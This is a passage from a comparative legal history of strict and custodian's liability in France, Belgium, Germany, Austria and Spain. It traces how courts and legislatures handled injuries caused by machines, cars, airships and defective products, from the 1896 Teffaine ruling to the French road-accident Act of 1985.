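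In exchange, article 2 barred the worker from relying on any other rule of law against his employer, so he gave up the chance of winning full damages in court. The Mons case gives an idea of the difference. The tribunal assumed that Dufer would have earned 3,000 francs a year and spent 2,200 of them on his family. Under the French Act, a widow with one child would have received about 890 francs a year from the employer on the same wage, because the Act applied its percentages in full only to the first 2,400 francs and at a quarter of the rate above that. They would have received nothing for their grief, and the child's share ended at the age of sixteen.

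A worker who caused the accident on purpose received nothing. A court could reduce the pension if the worker had committed an "inexcusable fault", or increase it if the employer had, but never beyond the wages actually lost. Under article 7 the victim also kept his ordinary claim against anyone other than the employer and his staff. A family like the Dufers could therefore still have sued the engine's maker for full damages, with the employer's payments reduced accordingly.

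Employers had fought the bill for years, but the Act let them calculate the cost of accidents in advance and treat it as an overhead. It also made them much less likely to be prosecuted. According to Hordern, employers made up 55 percent of those prosecuted over workplace accidents in the 1890s. After the Act such prosecutions almost disappeared, because the courts did not let injured workers join them, and with fixed payments nobody needed to examine the employer's conduct.

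The Act took effect on 1 July 1899, so *Teffaine* protected most industrial workers for only about three years. If the Act had been in force when Teffaine died, it would have covered his widow, because towing is transport by water and the tug had a steam engine. She would have received a pension without suing over the weld, but she could not have used article 1384 against Guissez and Cousin. To claim full damages, she would have had to sue Oriolle.

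Parliament did not repeal the judges' rule, however, so it remained available to everyone outside the Act, including passers-by, neighbours and workers in trades that the Act did not list. A landowner used it in the Toulouse railway case of 1902. Piret notes that its main field became road traffic, which caused hardly any accidents in 1896. When the rule began to cost fire insurers money, they turned to the legislature. An Act of 1922 again required victims of fires that spread from someone else's property to prove fault.

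### The same article in Belgium

Belgian workers had relied on article 1384 as well. In January 1894 a railway worker was putting a derailed mail wagon back on the track when a jack struck his foot. He sued the Belgian state for 25,000 francs and argued that he had nothing more to prove because the jack was in the state's custody. The Liège court of appeal upheld the judgment against him in November 1898, in the first of two rulings that month. It held that a victim had to prove either that the thing was defective or that its owner had failed to take precautions. The worker had not tried to show that the jack was faulty.

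The Belgian Cour de cassation finally recognised liability for things on 26 May 1904. Its advocate general, Edmond Janssens, started from the same wording that the Liège judges had used against victims. The code refers to the "act" of persons and the "act" of things together, so he argued that the word should mean the same for both. For persons it means a fault, and the only fault a thing can have is a defect. The victim therefore had to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness by the custodian.

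The argument is clever and a little absurd, and in 1943 the court replaced the idea that a thing could be at fault. It held instead that the custodian is at fault simply for having a defective thing in his custody. The thing must still be defective, and Pütz listed this among the conditions of liability in 2022. Once the victim has proved the defect, the custodian cannot escape liability by showing that someone else caused it.

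Belgian courts have made this proof easier over time. In 1920 the Cour de cassation accepted that a live electric cable lying on the ground was defective because of where it lay. In the 1943 case, about a burst water main, it allowed judges to infer a defect, without identifying it, if the accident could not otherwise have happened. But damage alone, such as a pipe bursting or goods catching fire, does not prove a defect.

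A Belgian court applying the 1904 rule would have decided *Teffaine* the same way as the French court, because experts had found the bad weld. The two countries' rules lead to different results when the cause of an explosion is unknown or when a machine without a defect injures someone. After 1930, a French pedestrian could rely on article 1384 against the custodian of a car that had no defect, while a Belgian pedestrian normally had to prove that the driver was at fault.

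Sympathy for injured workers cannot fully explain the Belgian change, because Belgium had passed its own Act on workplace accidents in 1903, a year before the ruling. In France, the judges had acted two years before Parliament. Piret, a professor and judge of the Belgian Cour de cassation, thought his court had been more timid than the French one but had relied on firmer legal grounds. He found the basis of the French presumption very thin and suspected that French courts had often protected victims at the expense of fairness, though he accepted that French victims were better protected.

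## Motor vehicles in France and the meaning of custody

Road accidents forced French courts to decide whether article 1384 applied when a person was operating the machine, a question *Teffaine* had left open. If a driver brakes too late and hits a child, most people would say that the driver hurt the child and that the car was only his tool. On that view, article 1382 governed the accident, and the child's family had to prove that the driver was at fault.

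The question became urgent only gradually. Ernst notes in the *General introduction* to a comparative history of traffic liability that railways needed new lines and giant companies from the start, while the first cars ran on existing roads and belonged to a few rich enthusiasts. France had no national Highway Code until 27 May 1921 (Flonneau, 2021, *1921, aux sources de la République routière*).

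### Lise Jand'heur and the lorry

On 22 April 1925 a lorry knocked down and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. There was no evidence that a defect in the lorry had caused the accident. In February 1927 the civil chamber of the Cour de cassation ruled in her favour under article 1384, reasoning that a car needs a custodian because of the dangers it creates for others. The court of appeal that reheard the case refused to follow this ruling. In its view, an accident caused by a moving car "under the impulsion and direction of man" was not the act of a thing, so she had to prove that the driver was at fault.

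The judges who resisted argued, reasonably, that people do most harm while using some object, so little would remain of the rule that victims must prove fault if article 1384 covered every such accident. But their own reading would have limited the article on the road to burst tyres, failed brakes and perhaps parked cars that rolled downhill. They also ignored that cars hurt so many people because their weight and speed turn small mistakes into serious injuries.

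Because a lower court had defied the civil chamber, the case went to the united chambers, the most solemn formation of the Cour de cassation. On 13 February 1930 they quashed the second judgment as well. In the reasons Piret reprints, the united chambers held that the law does not distinguish between things that a human hand operates and things that it does not. The thing need not have an inherent defect, because article 1384 ties liability "to the custody of the thing, not to the thing itself". The custodian escapes liability only by proving a chance event, force majeure or an outside cause for which he is not responsible. It is not enough for him to prove that he committed no fault, or that the cause of the accident remains unknown.

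The united chambers also replaced the misleading phrase "presumption of fault" with "presumption of responsibility." They left out the reference to danger that the civil chamber had used three years earlier, and French courts have not required the thing to be dangerous since. *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner 2012), an encyclopedia entry, identifies the lack of a danger requirement as the feature that separates the French rule from strict liability elsewhere, which usually depends on an abnormal danger.

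Suppose a driver is going slowly past a row of parked vans when a child runs out between them, too close for him to stop. Under article 1382 he is probably not at fault, so the child's family recovers nothing. After 1930 the custodian of the car had to show, to escape liability, that the child's appearance was both unforeseeable and unavoidable, and a court could easily find that it was foreseeable.

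### From footballs to near misses

French courts soon applied the rule to almost everything that people own. Piret's list for 1958 includes cliffs, handcarts, rifles, footballs, golf clubs, soda siphons and medical needles. In road cases, the courts did not always require contact between the vehicle and the victim. On 22 January 1940 the Cour de cassation applied the presumption against the motorist in two cases without such contact. In one, a motorist had suddenly cut across the path of a cyclist, who fell and died. In the other, a car's sharp turn had forced a motorcyclist to swerve into a passer-by. A cyclist who rode into a stationary car could also rely on the presumption, although the custodian could answer that the car had played a purely passive part.

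In a collision, each driver was the custodian of a thing that had hurt the other, so each was presumed liable. Some judges let the two presumptions cancel out and awarded neither party anything. The Cour de cassation rejected this approach in a 1933 case about a car and a bicycle. The motorist owed the cyclist for his injuries and the cyclist owed the motorist for the damage to his car, unless either could prove an outside cause.

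Passengers travelling for free fared worse, because from 1928 they had to prove the driver's fault, on the theory that they had accepted the risk or shared in the use of the car. In a 1956 case, a man driving around with his married lover in search of a hotel made a clumsy manoeuvre that killed her. Her husband and child relied on article 1384, so the court had to decide whether the driver had profited from giving her the lift. The judges held that only a financial profit counted, and the family lost.

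Piret thought this construction rather artificial for road accidents, because anyone who looks for the act of the car usually finds a specific human mistake. That is true, but it is a criticism of the explanation more than of the result, which was that victims no longer had to find the mistake and prove it, often against the word of the only other witness.

### Who is the custodian of a stolen car?

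The 1930 ruling made liability depend on custody without defining it. This hardly mattered when owners drove their own cars, but it became very important in *Franck*, in which a thief stole Franck's car and then had a fatal accident while driving it.

On 3 March 1936 the civil chamber of the Cour de cassation held that the custodian of a thing was the person with the legal right to direct it. A thief acquires no rights by stealing, so the owner of a stolen vehicle was still its custodian and had to pay. The judges could instead have chosen the person who profited from the thing, as the risk theory of Saleilles and Josserand suggested, but the court avoided any appearance of adopting that theory. They could also have chosen whoever was driving, but that would have made every chauffeur and lorry driver the custodian of his employer's vehicle, and such people often had no money to pay damages.

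The court of appeal in Besançon rejected the civil chamber's view. The case returned to the united chambers, which sided with the court of appeal on 2 December 1941. They held that the owner no longer had custody of his car because he had lost its use, direction and control, so he was not liable for the harm it caused. French courts have applied that test of custody ever since.

French courts treat custody as a question of fact. A borrower or hirer normally becomes the custodian. An employee driving for work does not, because he uses the vehicle on his employer's behalf and under the employer's orders, but he does become the custodian if he takes it on a trip of his own. An owner who lets a friend drive and sits beside him remains the custodian. According to Wagner, even a small child can be a custodian.

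Each of these answers follows sensibly from the test, and the result in *Franck* does not seem unfair to the owner. But the dead man's family could now claim only from the thief. The rule was supposed to guarantee victims a solvent defendant, and it failed when the person in control had no money or had disappeared. In 1951 the legislature partly addressed this problem by creating a guarantee fund for road victims who would otherwise have gone without compensation.

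### The exploding cylinder

The 1941 test assumes that whoever uses and directs a thing can also stop it from doing harm. This is roughly true of cars, but not of a sealed, pressurized container, which a carrier can handle but cannot open or inspect.

In *Oxygène liquide*, a cylinder exploded while a carrier was unloading it, and an expert could not establish why. The lower court treated the carrier as the custodian because he had physical possession of the cylinder. On 5 January 1956 the Cour de cassation quashed that judgment, holding that the owner remained responsible unless the recipient had also received every means of preventing the harm. Given the special nature of the containers and how they had been prepared, the lower court should have asked whether the carrier had the power "to control and supervise all their elements". The Cour de cassation's commercial chamber had protected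 the carrier in a similar case in 1953.

Legal scholars had a theory that fitted these rulings. It divides custody into custody of structure, held by whoever is responsible for the thing's internal make-up (often the manufacturer), and custody of behaviour, held by whoever is responsible for how it is used. If the carrier's men drop the cylinder on someone's foot, the carrier is liable, but if the cylinder bursts because of an internal flaw, the owner or manufacturer who kept control over its contents is liable.

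The division is fair to carriers, shopkeepers and others who handle things they cannot examine. But it burdens the victim, who has to know which kind of accident it was before deciding whom to sue. In *Oxygène liquide*, even the expert could not tell. Teffaine's widow did not face this problem under the 1896 ruling.

One example is the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981). A bottle of cider had exploded and injured a woman in the shop where she worked. She sued Volcker, which had supplied the cider, and Volcker sought reimbursement from the maker of the bottle and from the wholesaler that had delivered it to the shop. She won at first instance but lost in the court of appeal at Pau, which noted that she alone had seen the explosion and would not rely on her word that it was spontaneous. In July 1981 the Cour de cassation quashed the Pau judgment and sent the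 case to a third set of judges, in Toulouse.

Its reasoning did help later victims. The bottle had "an intrinsic dangerous propensity", so she did not have to prove that nothing outside it had set off the explosion. A commentary printed with the English translation explains the ruling as a presumption. If nobody can establish the cause, the judges assume that it lay inside the thing, and the custodian of the structure pays unless he proves otherwise. The commentator wanted to spare victims a "judicial marathon" in search of the right defendant. But the presumption identifies the defendant only as the custodian of the structure, who may be the owner, the manufacturer or, more rarely, someone else.

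The courts have since kept the division within narrow limits. They start from the assumption that one person has both kinds of custody, and a 2003 ruling confined the division to things that have a dangerous force of their own and an internal defect. Some French writers think the Act of 19 May 1998 made the division obsolete by giving victims a direct claim against the manufacturer of a defective product.

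### Insurance behind the judges' rule

Custodians' liability would have worked less well if they had been paying out of their own pockets. Piret, a judge, called it notorious that the French court was influenced by the number of motorists who carried insurance. The 1930 ruling contains nothing about insurance, and he gives no evidence beyond reputation. Still, his claim is easy to believe, since a judge will be less troubled by ordering a careful driver to compensate a child if an insurer pays. In 1958 the legislature made liability insurance compulsory for motorists. France had about 2.5 million cars in 1953 and 15.5 million in 1973, by which time nearly all of them were insured.

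Insurers rarely needed the courts to settle claims for damaged bodywork. The drivers filled in a joint account of the accident, and each insurer paid its own customer according to a scale that the insurers had agreed among themselves. In *Loi Badinter*, the Paris law professor André Tunc reports that an insurer told him one such case in 10,000 reached a judge. Injury claims were more likely to go to court. Courts received about 250 new traffic cases a day, and UNJF, which publishes online law courses, describes the case law as voluminous and complex.

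Ernst argues that the number of accidents drove legal change on the roads. Disputes over fault and causation are slow and expensive, and once there are thousands of them a country needs a standard procedure. He found that very similar insurance systems grew up in countries with different liability rules, and infers that the details of those rules may matter little to how such systems work. The experience of the Low Countries supports him. In the 1950s Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed on a draft law for compulsory motor insurance but not on when a motorist should be liable, so each kept its own position. The liability rules still mattered to injured people, though, because Luxembourg had followed the French courts and Belgium had not.

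### Desmares and the revolt of the lower courts

French judges also reduced a victim's damages if she had contributed to the accident, and refused them altogether if the custodian could not have foreseen or avoided her conduct. This became hard to defend once insurance was compulsory. Tunc observed that a reckless driver paid nothing because his insurer paid for him, while a pedestrian who forgot to look could lose everything, so civil liability deterred only potential victims. He overstated the driver's immunity, since insurers charge more to drivers with bad records, and Tunc's own insurer halved his premium for a good one. But a higher premium is much smaller than the damages a pedestrian could lose after a crippling injury.

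The second civil chamber of the Cour de cassation tried to end this on its own in *Desmares v. Charles*, decided on 21 July 1982. A car had struck Mr and Mrs Charles as they crossed a four-lane road at rush hour, on or near a pedestrian crossing and under working street lights. The judges held that a victim's conduct could not reduce the custodian's liability, "even in part", unless the custodian could neither have foreseen nor avoided it. A driver can expect people near a crossing at rush hour, so it no longer mattered whether the couple had been careless.

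Radio and television announced the ruling, and most national newspapers put it on their front pages, which Tunc says had never happened to a French judgment. Many lower courts refused to apply it. Three years later the courts of appeal were evenly divided, so an injured pedestrian's compensation depended on where in France the accident had happened.

Critics found two flaws in the new rule. The chamber applied it to the custodian of any object, including people who had no insurance. It also produced an absurd result when the victim had been careless, since a custodian who had done nothing wrong paid in full, while a defendant proved to be at fault under article 1382 paid reduced damages. On 6 April 1987, with a statute now covering road accidents, the same chamber went back to reducing damages for the victim's fault. Commentators explain the 1982 ruling as a call for reform that had served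 its purpose. If so, the judges used the people in their cases to put pressure on Parliament, and as a side effect they changed the law on other objects, such as golf clubs and soda siphons, for almost five years.

### The Act of 5 July 1985

Proposals for a special compensation system were much older. Picard proposed a no-fault insurance scheme in 1930, the year of the *Jand'heur* ruling. In 1964 the justice minister Jean Foyer convened a committee on reform, but gave up because the bar and the insurance industry fiercely opposed it. Robert Badinter tried again when he became justice minister in 1981, with a smaller commission that included Tunc. By then the insurers had changed their minds, because they had realized they could run a no-fault system themselves and save on administration. The lawyers were still opposed, and Tunc gives the 250 cases a day as the obvious reason.

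Parliament passed the Act unanimously and applied it at once, even to past accidents and pending cases. It covers accidents involving a motor vehicle, except trains and trams on their own tracks. Under article 2, neither the driver nor the custodian can plead force majeure. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers receive full compensation for their injuries whatever their fault, unless that fault was "inexcusable" and the only cause of the accident. Victims under sixteen, over seventy or with a severe disability lose compensation only if they sought the injury on purpose. The insurer must make the victim a reasonable offer within a reasonable time.

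Drivers did badly out of the compromise. An injured driver's own fault still reduces his compensation, and where only property is damaged, the owner's fault reduces his. Badinter accepted these limits because he could not win a majority if premiums rose. He did not expect them to make anyone drive better. Insurers quickly sold drivers separate cover for their own injuries. Tunc paid 280 francs a year for his in 1991, about the price of a tank of petrol.

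Some courts hostile to the Act relabelled ordinary carelessness as inexcusable. On 20 July 1987 the Cour de cassation reviewed eleven cases in which courts of appeal had refused to compensate a pedestrian, and quashed ten of those rulings. *Ouradi v. Gabet* (1987), decided that day, defines an inexcusable fault as one that is voluntary and exceptionally grave, and that exposes the victim without good reason to a danger of which he should have been aware. A man who ran into the road near a protected crossing, straight in front of a slow-moving car, recovered in full. The one pedestrian whose claim failed had climbed over an embankment and a low wall between two carriageways at night, and had jumped down in front of a car.

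### What the Act kept from article 1384

When it passed the Act of 5 July 1985, Parliament thought it was adjusting the defences available under the existing rules. The members who reported on the bill in both houses said that the custodian was liable under article 1384 and the driver under article 1382, and the Act does not expressly make anyone liable. The Cour de cassation nevertheless decided in 1987 that the Act was a complete system that replaced those articles. It used article 2 to identify who must pay, although that article mentions the driver and the custodian only to deprive them of a defence. Chabas (1997), in *Dix ans d'application de la loi du 5 juillet 1985*, objects that neither the text nor the debates support this reading, and he is right about the debates. The court's reading closely resembles what it did with article 1384 in 1896.

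The main practical effect is that the victim need only show that the car was "involved" in the accident, not that it caused the accident in the way article 1384 required. A motorcycle was involved when its wheel caught the scarf of a girl walking beside it. So was a trailer on a mountain road that made an oncoming driver swerve into the rock face, killing his passenger. The judges took ideas like these from their own rulings on accidents without contact. After some hesitation, they held in 1995 that a parked car is involved whenever there was contact with it.

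| | Article 1384, as the judges applied it | Act of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The custodian | The custodian and the driver |
| Test of custody | Use, direction and control | The same, taken from article 1384 |
| Link to the accident | The vehicle helped to cause the harm | The vehicle was involved |
| Force majeure | A complete defence | No defence |
| Injured pedestrian's ordinary carelessness | Reduced her damages, except where courts followed *Desmares* | No effect |
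| Injured driver's ordinary carelessness | Reduced his damages | Reduces his damages |

Keeping the old test of custody caused trouble when the driver was not the custodian and one of them was hurt. The Cour de cassation held that the driver is automatically liable to the custodian, but that the custodian is liable to the driver only if he was at fault. Chabas found no justification for the difference.

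The Act did reduce litigation. According to an insurance expert whom Tunc quotes, 28 percent of claims for death or permanent disability went to court before the reform, and 12 percent did about six years after it. Tunc had campaigned for reform for decades, but the figures come from the industry that was paying the claims, and the fall is too large to dismiss. Article 1384 remains in force outside road traffic and the other fields with their own statutes, as what Wagner calls a fall-back provision.

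French firms began selling petrol cars around 1890. The courts took some forty years from then to settle that a custodian's liability for a car did not depend on whether someone was driving it, and about fifty to define who the custodian is. Pedestrians gained a right to compensation despite their own carelessness only after ninety-five years, through an act of Parliament. The early delay did less harm than its length suggests because there were few cars, but Lise Jand'heur waited almost five years between her accident and the ruling that bears her name, and another court still had to apply it. The ruling may also have slowed the legislature, because once most victims had a claim that insurers would pay, a new system seemed less urgent. German judges did not have to decide whether a car with a driver counted as a thing, because Germany had enacted a special statute on motor vehicles in 1909.

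## Germany, Austria and Spain: duties, analogy and the burden of proof

The German Act of 1909 covered only motor vehicles. For machines that no statute mentioned, German judges applied the fault rules of the civil code, however dangerous the machine was. Austrian judges had similar statutes but extended them to other machines. Spanish judges kept the fault requirement but made some defendants prove that they were not at fault.

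### One statute for each machine

The Imperial Liability Act of 1871 made strict liability for railway accidents the law throughout the new German Empire, 33 years after Prussia's Act. Under §1, a railway company had to pay when its operations killed or injured someone, unless it proved an act of God or the victim's own fault. It could not contract out of this liability. The rule in §2 was much more lenient for mines and factories, whose owners had to pay only if a manager or other representative was at fault.

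Brüggemeier attributes the difference to resistance from heavy industry. Its defenders argued that care could usually prevent railway accidents, whereas many mining accidents came from natural forces. Savigny had defended the Prussian Act with nearly the opposite claim, that no precautions could make a railway safe. Injured workers received compulsory accident insurance in 1884 instead.

Motor vehicles came next. An official count in 1907 found about 10,000 cars and 15,000 motorcycles. The deputy Gröber and others moved in the Reichstag for a law that would free the operator from liability only in cases of force majeure or the victim's own fault. The Act of 3 May 1909 was milder. It allowed the defence of an "inevitable event", which covered accidents caused by the victim, an outsider or an animal, if both the operator and the driver had taken the highest care. It also capped damages to keep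 insurance premiums affordable. Still, according to Commercial Motor's *From Our Berlin Correspondent*, owners of industrial vehicles in Berlin immediately formed an association to defend their interests.

The 1909 Act protected people outside the vehicle and left passengers to the law of contract. The Reichsgericht's *RGZ 87, 64* (1915) records a collision in July 1913 between a tram and a taxi, which injured a family of three riding in the taxi. The family claimed against the tram company under the 1871 Act, and the company, which blamed the taxi driver alone, then sued him and the taxi's owner. The family had a strict liability claim against the tram company but none against the taxi's owner. The legislature did not extend strict liability to passengers travelling free until 2002.

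An Act of 1922 dealt with aircraft. It was the strictest of the three because its text gave the operator no defence, but it too capped liability, and it required operators to insure. The courts read it broadly and applied it to damage that low-flying aircraft caused on the ground, including, in 1938, damage to a stock of silver foxes.

| | Railways, 1871 | Motor vehicles, 1909 | Aircraft, 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
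| Harm covered | Death and injury | Death, injury and damage to property | Death, injury and damage to property |
| Defence | Act of God, or the victim's fault | Inevitable event | None in the text |
| Cap on damages | No | Yes | Yes |

The legislature amended the statutes as technology changed. The Bundestag bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* rewrote §1 of the 1871 Act to cover suspended railways as well as those on rails. In 2017 Germany added rules on highly and fully automated cars (Magnus 2019) to the Road Traffic Act, which is the 1909 statute under a later name.

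### The Zeppelin at Echterdingen

On 5 August 1908 a Zeppelin airship was flying from Mainz to its base at Friedrichshafen when engine failure forced it down in a field near Echterdingen. Thousands of people came to see it, and soldiers cordoned off the field. That afternoon a storm tore the airship from its moorings and dragged it about 1,200 metres, until it exploded. The anchor chain struck a spectator, who sued.

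The spectator's case reached the Reichsgericht in January 1912, ten years before Germany had an Act on aircraft. In *RGZ 78, 171* (1912), the judges refused to apply the code's strict liability for animals, the Act of 1871 or the Act of 1909 to flying, because these were exceptions to liability for fault. They also rejected the "older view" that running something dangerous is itself a fault, which the Munich judges had applied to locomotives in 1861. The spectator therefore had to prove that the defendant had been careless.

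The judges accepted that the defendant owed exceptional care, partly because nobody had much experience of landing such an airship, but they held that he had taken it. Forty men had held down the front of the airship and thirty the rear, which they left free to swing with the wind. A second, extraordinarily violent gust hit the airship from the side before it could turn. On one side of the field, soldiers formed the cordon without ropes because the ropes had run out. The court of appeal acknowledged that a much wider cordon would probably have spared the spectator, but the Reichsgericht thought the defendant had done all that anyone could expect. The judges added that it would be unjust to ban such flights merely because some danger always remained.

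This reasoning is somewhat circular. The judges demanded more care because airships were new, but measured that care by "prevailing experience", of which there was very little. Fault liability tends to favour the first users of a machine, because they can hardly neglect precautions that nobody has yet discovered.

The refusal to extend the statutes may have made no difference to this spectator, however. The judges also described the storm as an act of God, which was a complete defence under the railway Act. A French court that shared their view of the storm would also have found the defendant not liable under article 1384. The Act of 1922 would have given the spectator his best chance, if a moored airship counts as one in operation, but it came fourteen years after the accident.

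### Why the judges would not extend the statutes

The Zeppelin ruling is an early application of the enumeration principle. Max-EuP's *Strict Liability* (2012), an encyclopedia entry, explains that the civil code of 1900 required fault except for harm caused by animals, and that the legislature then introduced strict liability through separate statutes rather than a general clause. The drafters did not want to overload the code with special provisions, and political attempts to include strict liability in it had failed. On this view, a judge who applied the railway Act to an airship would be overriding a deliberate choice by the legislature.

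Extending strict liability was also difficult in practice, because the statutes differ in the harm they cover, the defences they allow and the caps they set. A judge who wanted to extend it to airships in 1912 would have had to decide whether the operator could plead an inevitable event or only an act of God, and whether his liability had a limit. The limit would have been the harder question, because a court can't easily derive a sum of money from legal reasoning. French judges never faced this problem, because they drew a single rule from a single sentence and left damages unlimited.

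The principle's weakness is that the usual arguments for strict liability also apply to machines that are not on the list. Brüggemeier finds three such arguments in German legal writing since the 1880s: the public has to tolerate a dangerous technology for the sake of progress, so those who run it should guarantee against the harm; they can spread the cost through prices and insurance; and they are best placed to reduce the danger. All three applied as much to airships and steamships as to railways, yet Germany has never had a strict liability statute for steamships. The lawmakers of 1871 thought that shipowners' liability for their crews was enough, although that helps a victim only if a crew member did something wrong.

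Werro and Büyüksagis (2015) observe in *The bounds between negligence and strict liability* that when a legal system bars analogy, similar risks can lead to different kinds of liability. German scholars proposed a general clause several times between the 1960s and the 1980s, to replace or supplement the separate statutes, but the legislature adopted none of these proposals.

### Duties to secure a source of danger

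German judges had more freedom to develop liability for fault. The code makes a person liable for carelessly injuring someone, which fits a man who throws a stone better than a firm that leaves a shaft uncovered. The courts therefore developed a duty to secure sources of danger. Anyone who creates or controls a danger must take reasonable precautions to protect others, and failing to do so counts as fault even though it is an omission.

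This duty also addressed a problem with employers' liability for their workers. Under §831 of the code, an employer can escape liability for a worker's wrong by proving that he chose and supervised the worker properly, which a large firm can often do. If the firm itself has a duty to organise its business safely, the victim can argue instead that its procedures were bad, and proof that it hired one worker carefully does not defeat that claim. Brüggemeier describes this as filling a gap between the liability of employers and that of individuals, and dates it to the years after 1900.

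Judges demand greater precautions when the danger is greater, as they did of the airship's owner. *Strict liability in contemporary European codification* (2018) lists this duty, analogy and the French liability of custodians as ways of broadening strict liability. That fairly describes where the case law tends to lead. But the victim still has to identify a missing precaution and persuade the court that the defendant should have taken it. The spectator at Echterdingen argued that the owner should have used more ropes, but lost the case.

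### Four thousand dead chickens

The difficulty is worse when everything relevant happened inside the defendant's factory. On 19 November 1963 a vet vaccinated a chicken farmer's flock, and a few days later fowl plague broke out and killed more than 4,000 birds. The disease also appeared at other farms that had used the same batch of vaccine, and laboratories found bacteria and live virus in some of the bottles. A public institute had inspected the batch in October, before the maker filled the bottles.

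She had bought nothing from the maker, so the lower courts, wanting to help her, had to stretch contract law by treating the vet's contract with the maker as protecting his clients. In *BGHZ 51, 91* (1968), the Bundesgerichtshof, West Germany's highest civil court, rejected this and several other theories that scholars had offered. It held that a brand name or an advertisement is not a promise to pay for damage. The scholar Diederichsen had argued that manufacturers were already strictly liable under existing law. The court answered that extending the strict liability statutes to products was "forbidden to judges", and noted that most of those statutes capped damages.

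The court then upheld her claim under the code's ordinary fault rules by changing who had to prove what. She had to show that the vaccine was defective when it left the maker and that the defect had killed her birds. Once she had shown this, the maker had to prove that it was not to blame for the defect.

The judges held that selling harmful medicine breached a protective statute, the Medicines Act, and that whoever breaches such a statute must prove he was not at fault. They said the rule would be the same without the Act, because only the maker knows its own processes, and an outsider usually cannot find out whether a defect came from bad management, a worker's mistake or something nobody could have foreseen. The code already reversed the burden of proof in a few places, for example against the possessor of a collapsed building. The judges said that modern production required the law of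 evidence to develop in the same direction.

The maker could not meet this burden. Its expert thought the bacteria had probably got in while workers poured the vaccine by hand into the large bottles. He called this an older method, tolerable but in need of improvement, and recommended a better workbench with ultraviolet light, dry sterilisers, and gauges to show whether the steriliser had reached the right temperature. He still concluded that the firm met normal requirements and had not been careless. The judges disagreed, because the improvements he recommended were neither technically nor financially excessive and might have prevented the contamination.

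This is close to strict liability. A maker that cannot explain a defect has to pay, and following the usual practice of its industry may not be a defence. The court also rejected a previously common defence, in which the maker merely suggested how the defect might have arisen without its fault. Victims could also recover more than under the special statutes, because fault liability has no cap and, until 2002, was generally the only basis for recovering for pain and suffering, with exceptions such as injuries by animals.

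The rule still leaves gaps that matter when a product is new. The judges mentioned defects that nobody could have foreseen in the existing state of science, and a maker is not liable if it proves that its defect was one of these. The tug's owners in Teffaine had no such defence, because French law did not excuse them for a hidden flaw. The rule also helps only people who can prove a defect, so it does not help someone injured by a sound machine. The judges left open whether a farmer or a one-man business would have to meet the same burden.

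The court said judges should leave strict liability to the legislature, but the same judgment changed the outcome for people harmed by factory goods. It could say with some justification that it had changed only a rule of evidence. However, a firm whose records do not show whether it was at fault cannot prove that it was not, so it is liable just as it would be under strict liability.

### Austria: extending the statutes

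Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), extended liability statutes by analogy, which the Reichsgericht had refused to do. German liability statutes, including the Act of 1871, were still in force in Austria after the Second World War, and the Austrian judges applied their principles to dangerous businesses of every kind. Austria later passed its own Act on railways and motor vehicles, whose opening section (JUSLINE, *§ 1 EKHG Anwendungsbereich*) has been in force since June 1959. Judges have extended that Act too.

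The reasons are clearest in a case about a circus tent. Its owner put it up for five or six days near a magnesite works, claimed that the fumes had destroyed the canvas, and lost in court. Her lawyer neither appealed nor told her about the judgment, so she sued him, and the courts had to decide whether an appeal would have succeeded. The OGH (1958) held that if the fumes could quickly ruin ordinary cloth, the works was a dangerous business and she would not have needed to prove fault. The judges reasoned that the law does not forbid dangerous machines, but the loss should fall on the business that runs them, profits from them and can reduce the danger. The works had objected that every plant burning coal in the same way would then be dangerous. The court agreed that they would be, if they constantly endangered the public.

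The leading statement of the rule comes from a fireworks case. In May 1970 a team fired rockets from a boat on the Danube during a fair at Linz, and one flew straight into an exhibition tent. The tent's owner alleged carelessness. The pyrotechnician who ran the business was not there that evening. Although neither side had raised strict liability, the OGH (1973) held that the pyrotechnician was liable for the typical danger of his business unless he proved that the accident was due to the victim's fault, force majeure or an outsider's fault. Any uncertainty about what had happened counted against him. The OGH sent the case back to the trial court to settle the facts.

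The test is whether a business, by its general nature and merely by operating, endangers others well beyond the normal risks of modern life. A normally harmless business does not qualify just because particular circumstances make it dangerous. The judges borrowed the jurist Ehrenzweig's description of operators who are allowed to unleash elemental forces, send heavy masses along at enormous speed or undermine solid ground. The law would forbid these activities if it considered only the people they endanger.

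By 1973 the OGH had classed a munitions factory, dangling high-voltage wires, an industrial railway and a chairlift as dangerous businesses, but not farms, bakeries, building firms, a waterworks, a circus, a concrete mixer or a news agency. Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. In February 1960 a fault in a ski tow lifted two women about eight metres into the air and dropped them. The OGH (1966) held that a ski tow was neither a railway nor a dangerous business, so they could claim only for fault under their contract with the operator. If they had fallen from a chairlift, they would not have needed to prove fault.

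Later judges tightened the test. The OGH (1995) required both a raised probability of harm and a danger of exceptionally large harm, and the court has repeated this since. It has refused to impose strict liability for go-karts, a self-service solarium and an escalator. A 2017 decision, which the OGH (2017) lists under the current test, denied strict liability for the hot floor of a bathtub in a clinic. In 2015 the judges refused to extend the statutes to certificates that made foreign shares tradable in Austria, because the certificates did not make investing substantially riskier.

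In a 1988 case, a man suing over a ghost train argued that the ride was dangerous in general because all its cars had the same design fault. The OGH disagreed, treating the fault as a special circumstance of that ride. A flaw that a manufacturer repeats in every copy of a product therefore does not turn its use into a dangerous business.

Austria's experience supports the German worry that analogy makes liability uncertain, but not the worry that it would displace fault-based liability. Judges have had to decide one at a time whether strict liability covers ski tows, solariums and lawn tractors, and an operator with a new machine cannot be sure in advance whether it will apply. But the OGH has refused to extend strict liability much more often than it has agreed to, and Nitsch, writing about environmental damage, finds that this route to compensation works only within narrow limits.

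### Spain: making the risk-taker prove his care

Spanish judges could not follow the French, because the Spanish code of 1889 contains a general clause on fault but no sentence about things in one's custody. They also had little special legislation to extend. Ernst contrasts Spain and England with Germany, which had statutory strict liability for railways. In 1934 reformers proposed a no-fault insurance scheme for road accidents, but it was not adopted.

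From the 1940s the Spanish Supreme Court instead shifted the burden of proof, first in road accidents and then in other activities that put people at risk. Whoever created the risk had to prove that they had taken every precaution, and judges tended to infer from the accident itself that they had missed one. Decades later the court limited this reversal to activities with an abnormally high risk, so a customer who slips on the stairs of a bar has to prove what the owner did wrong.

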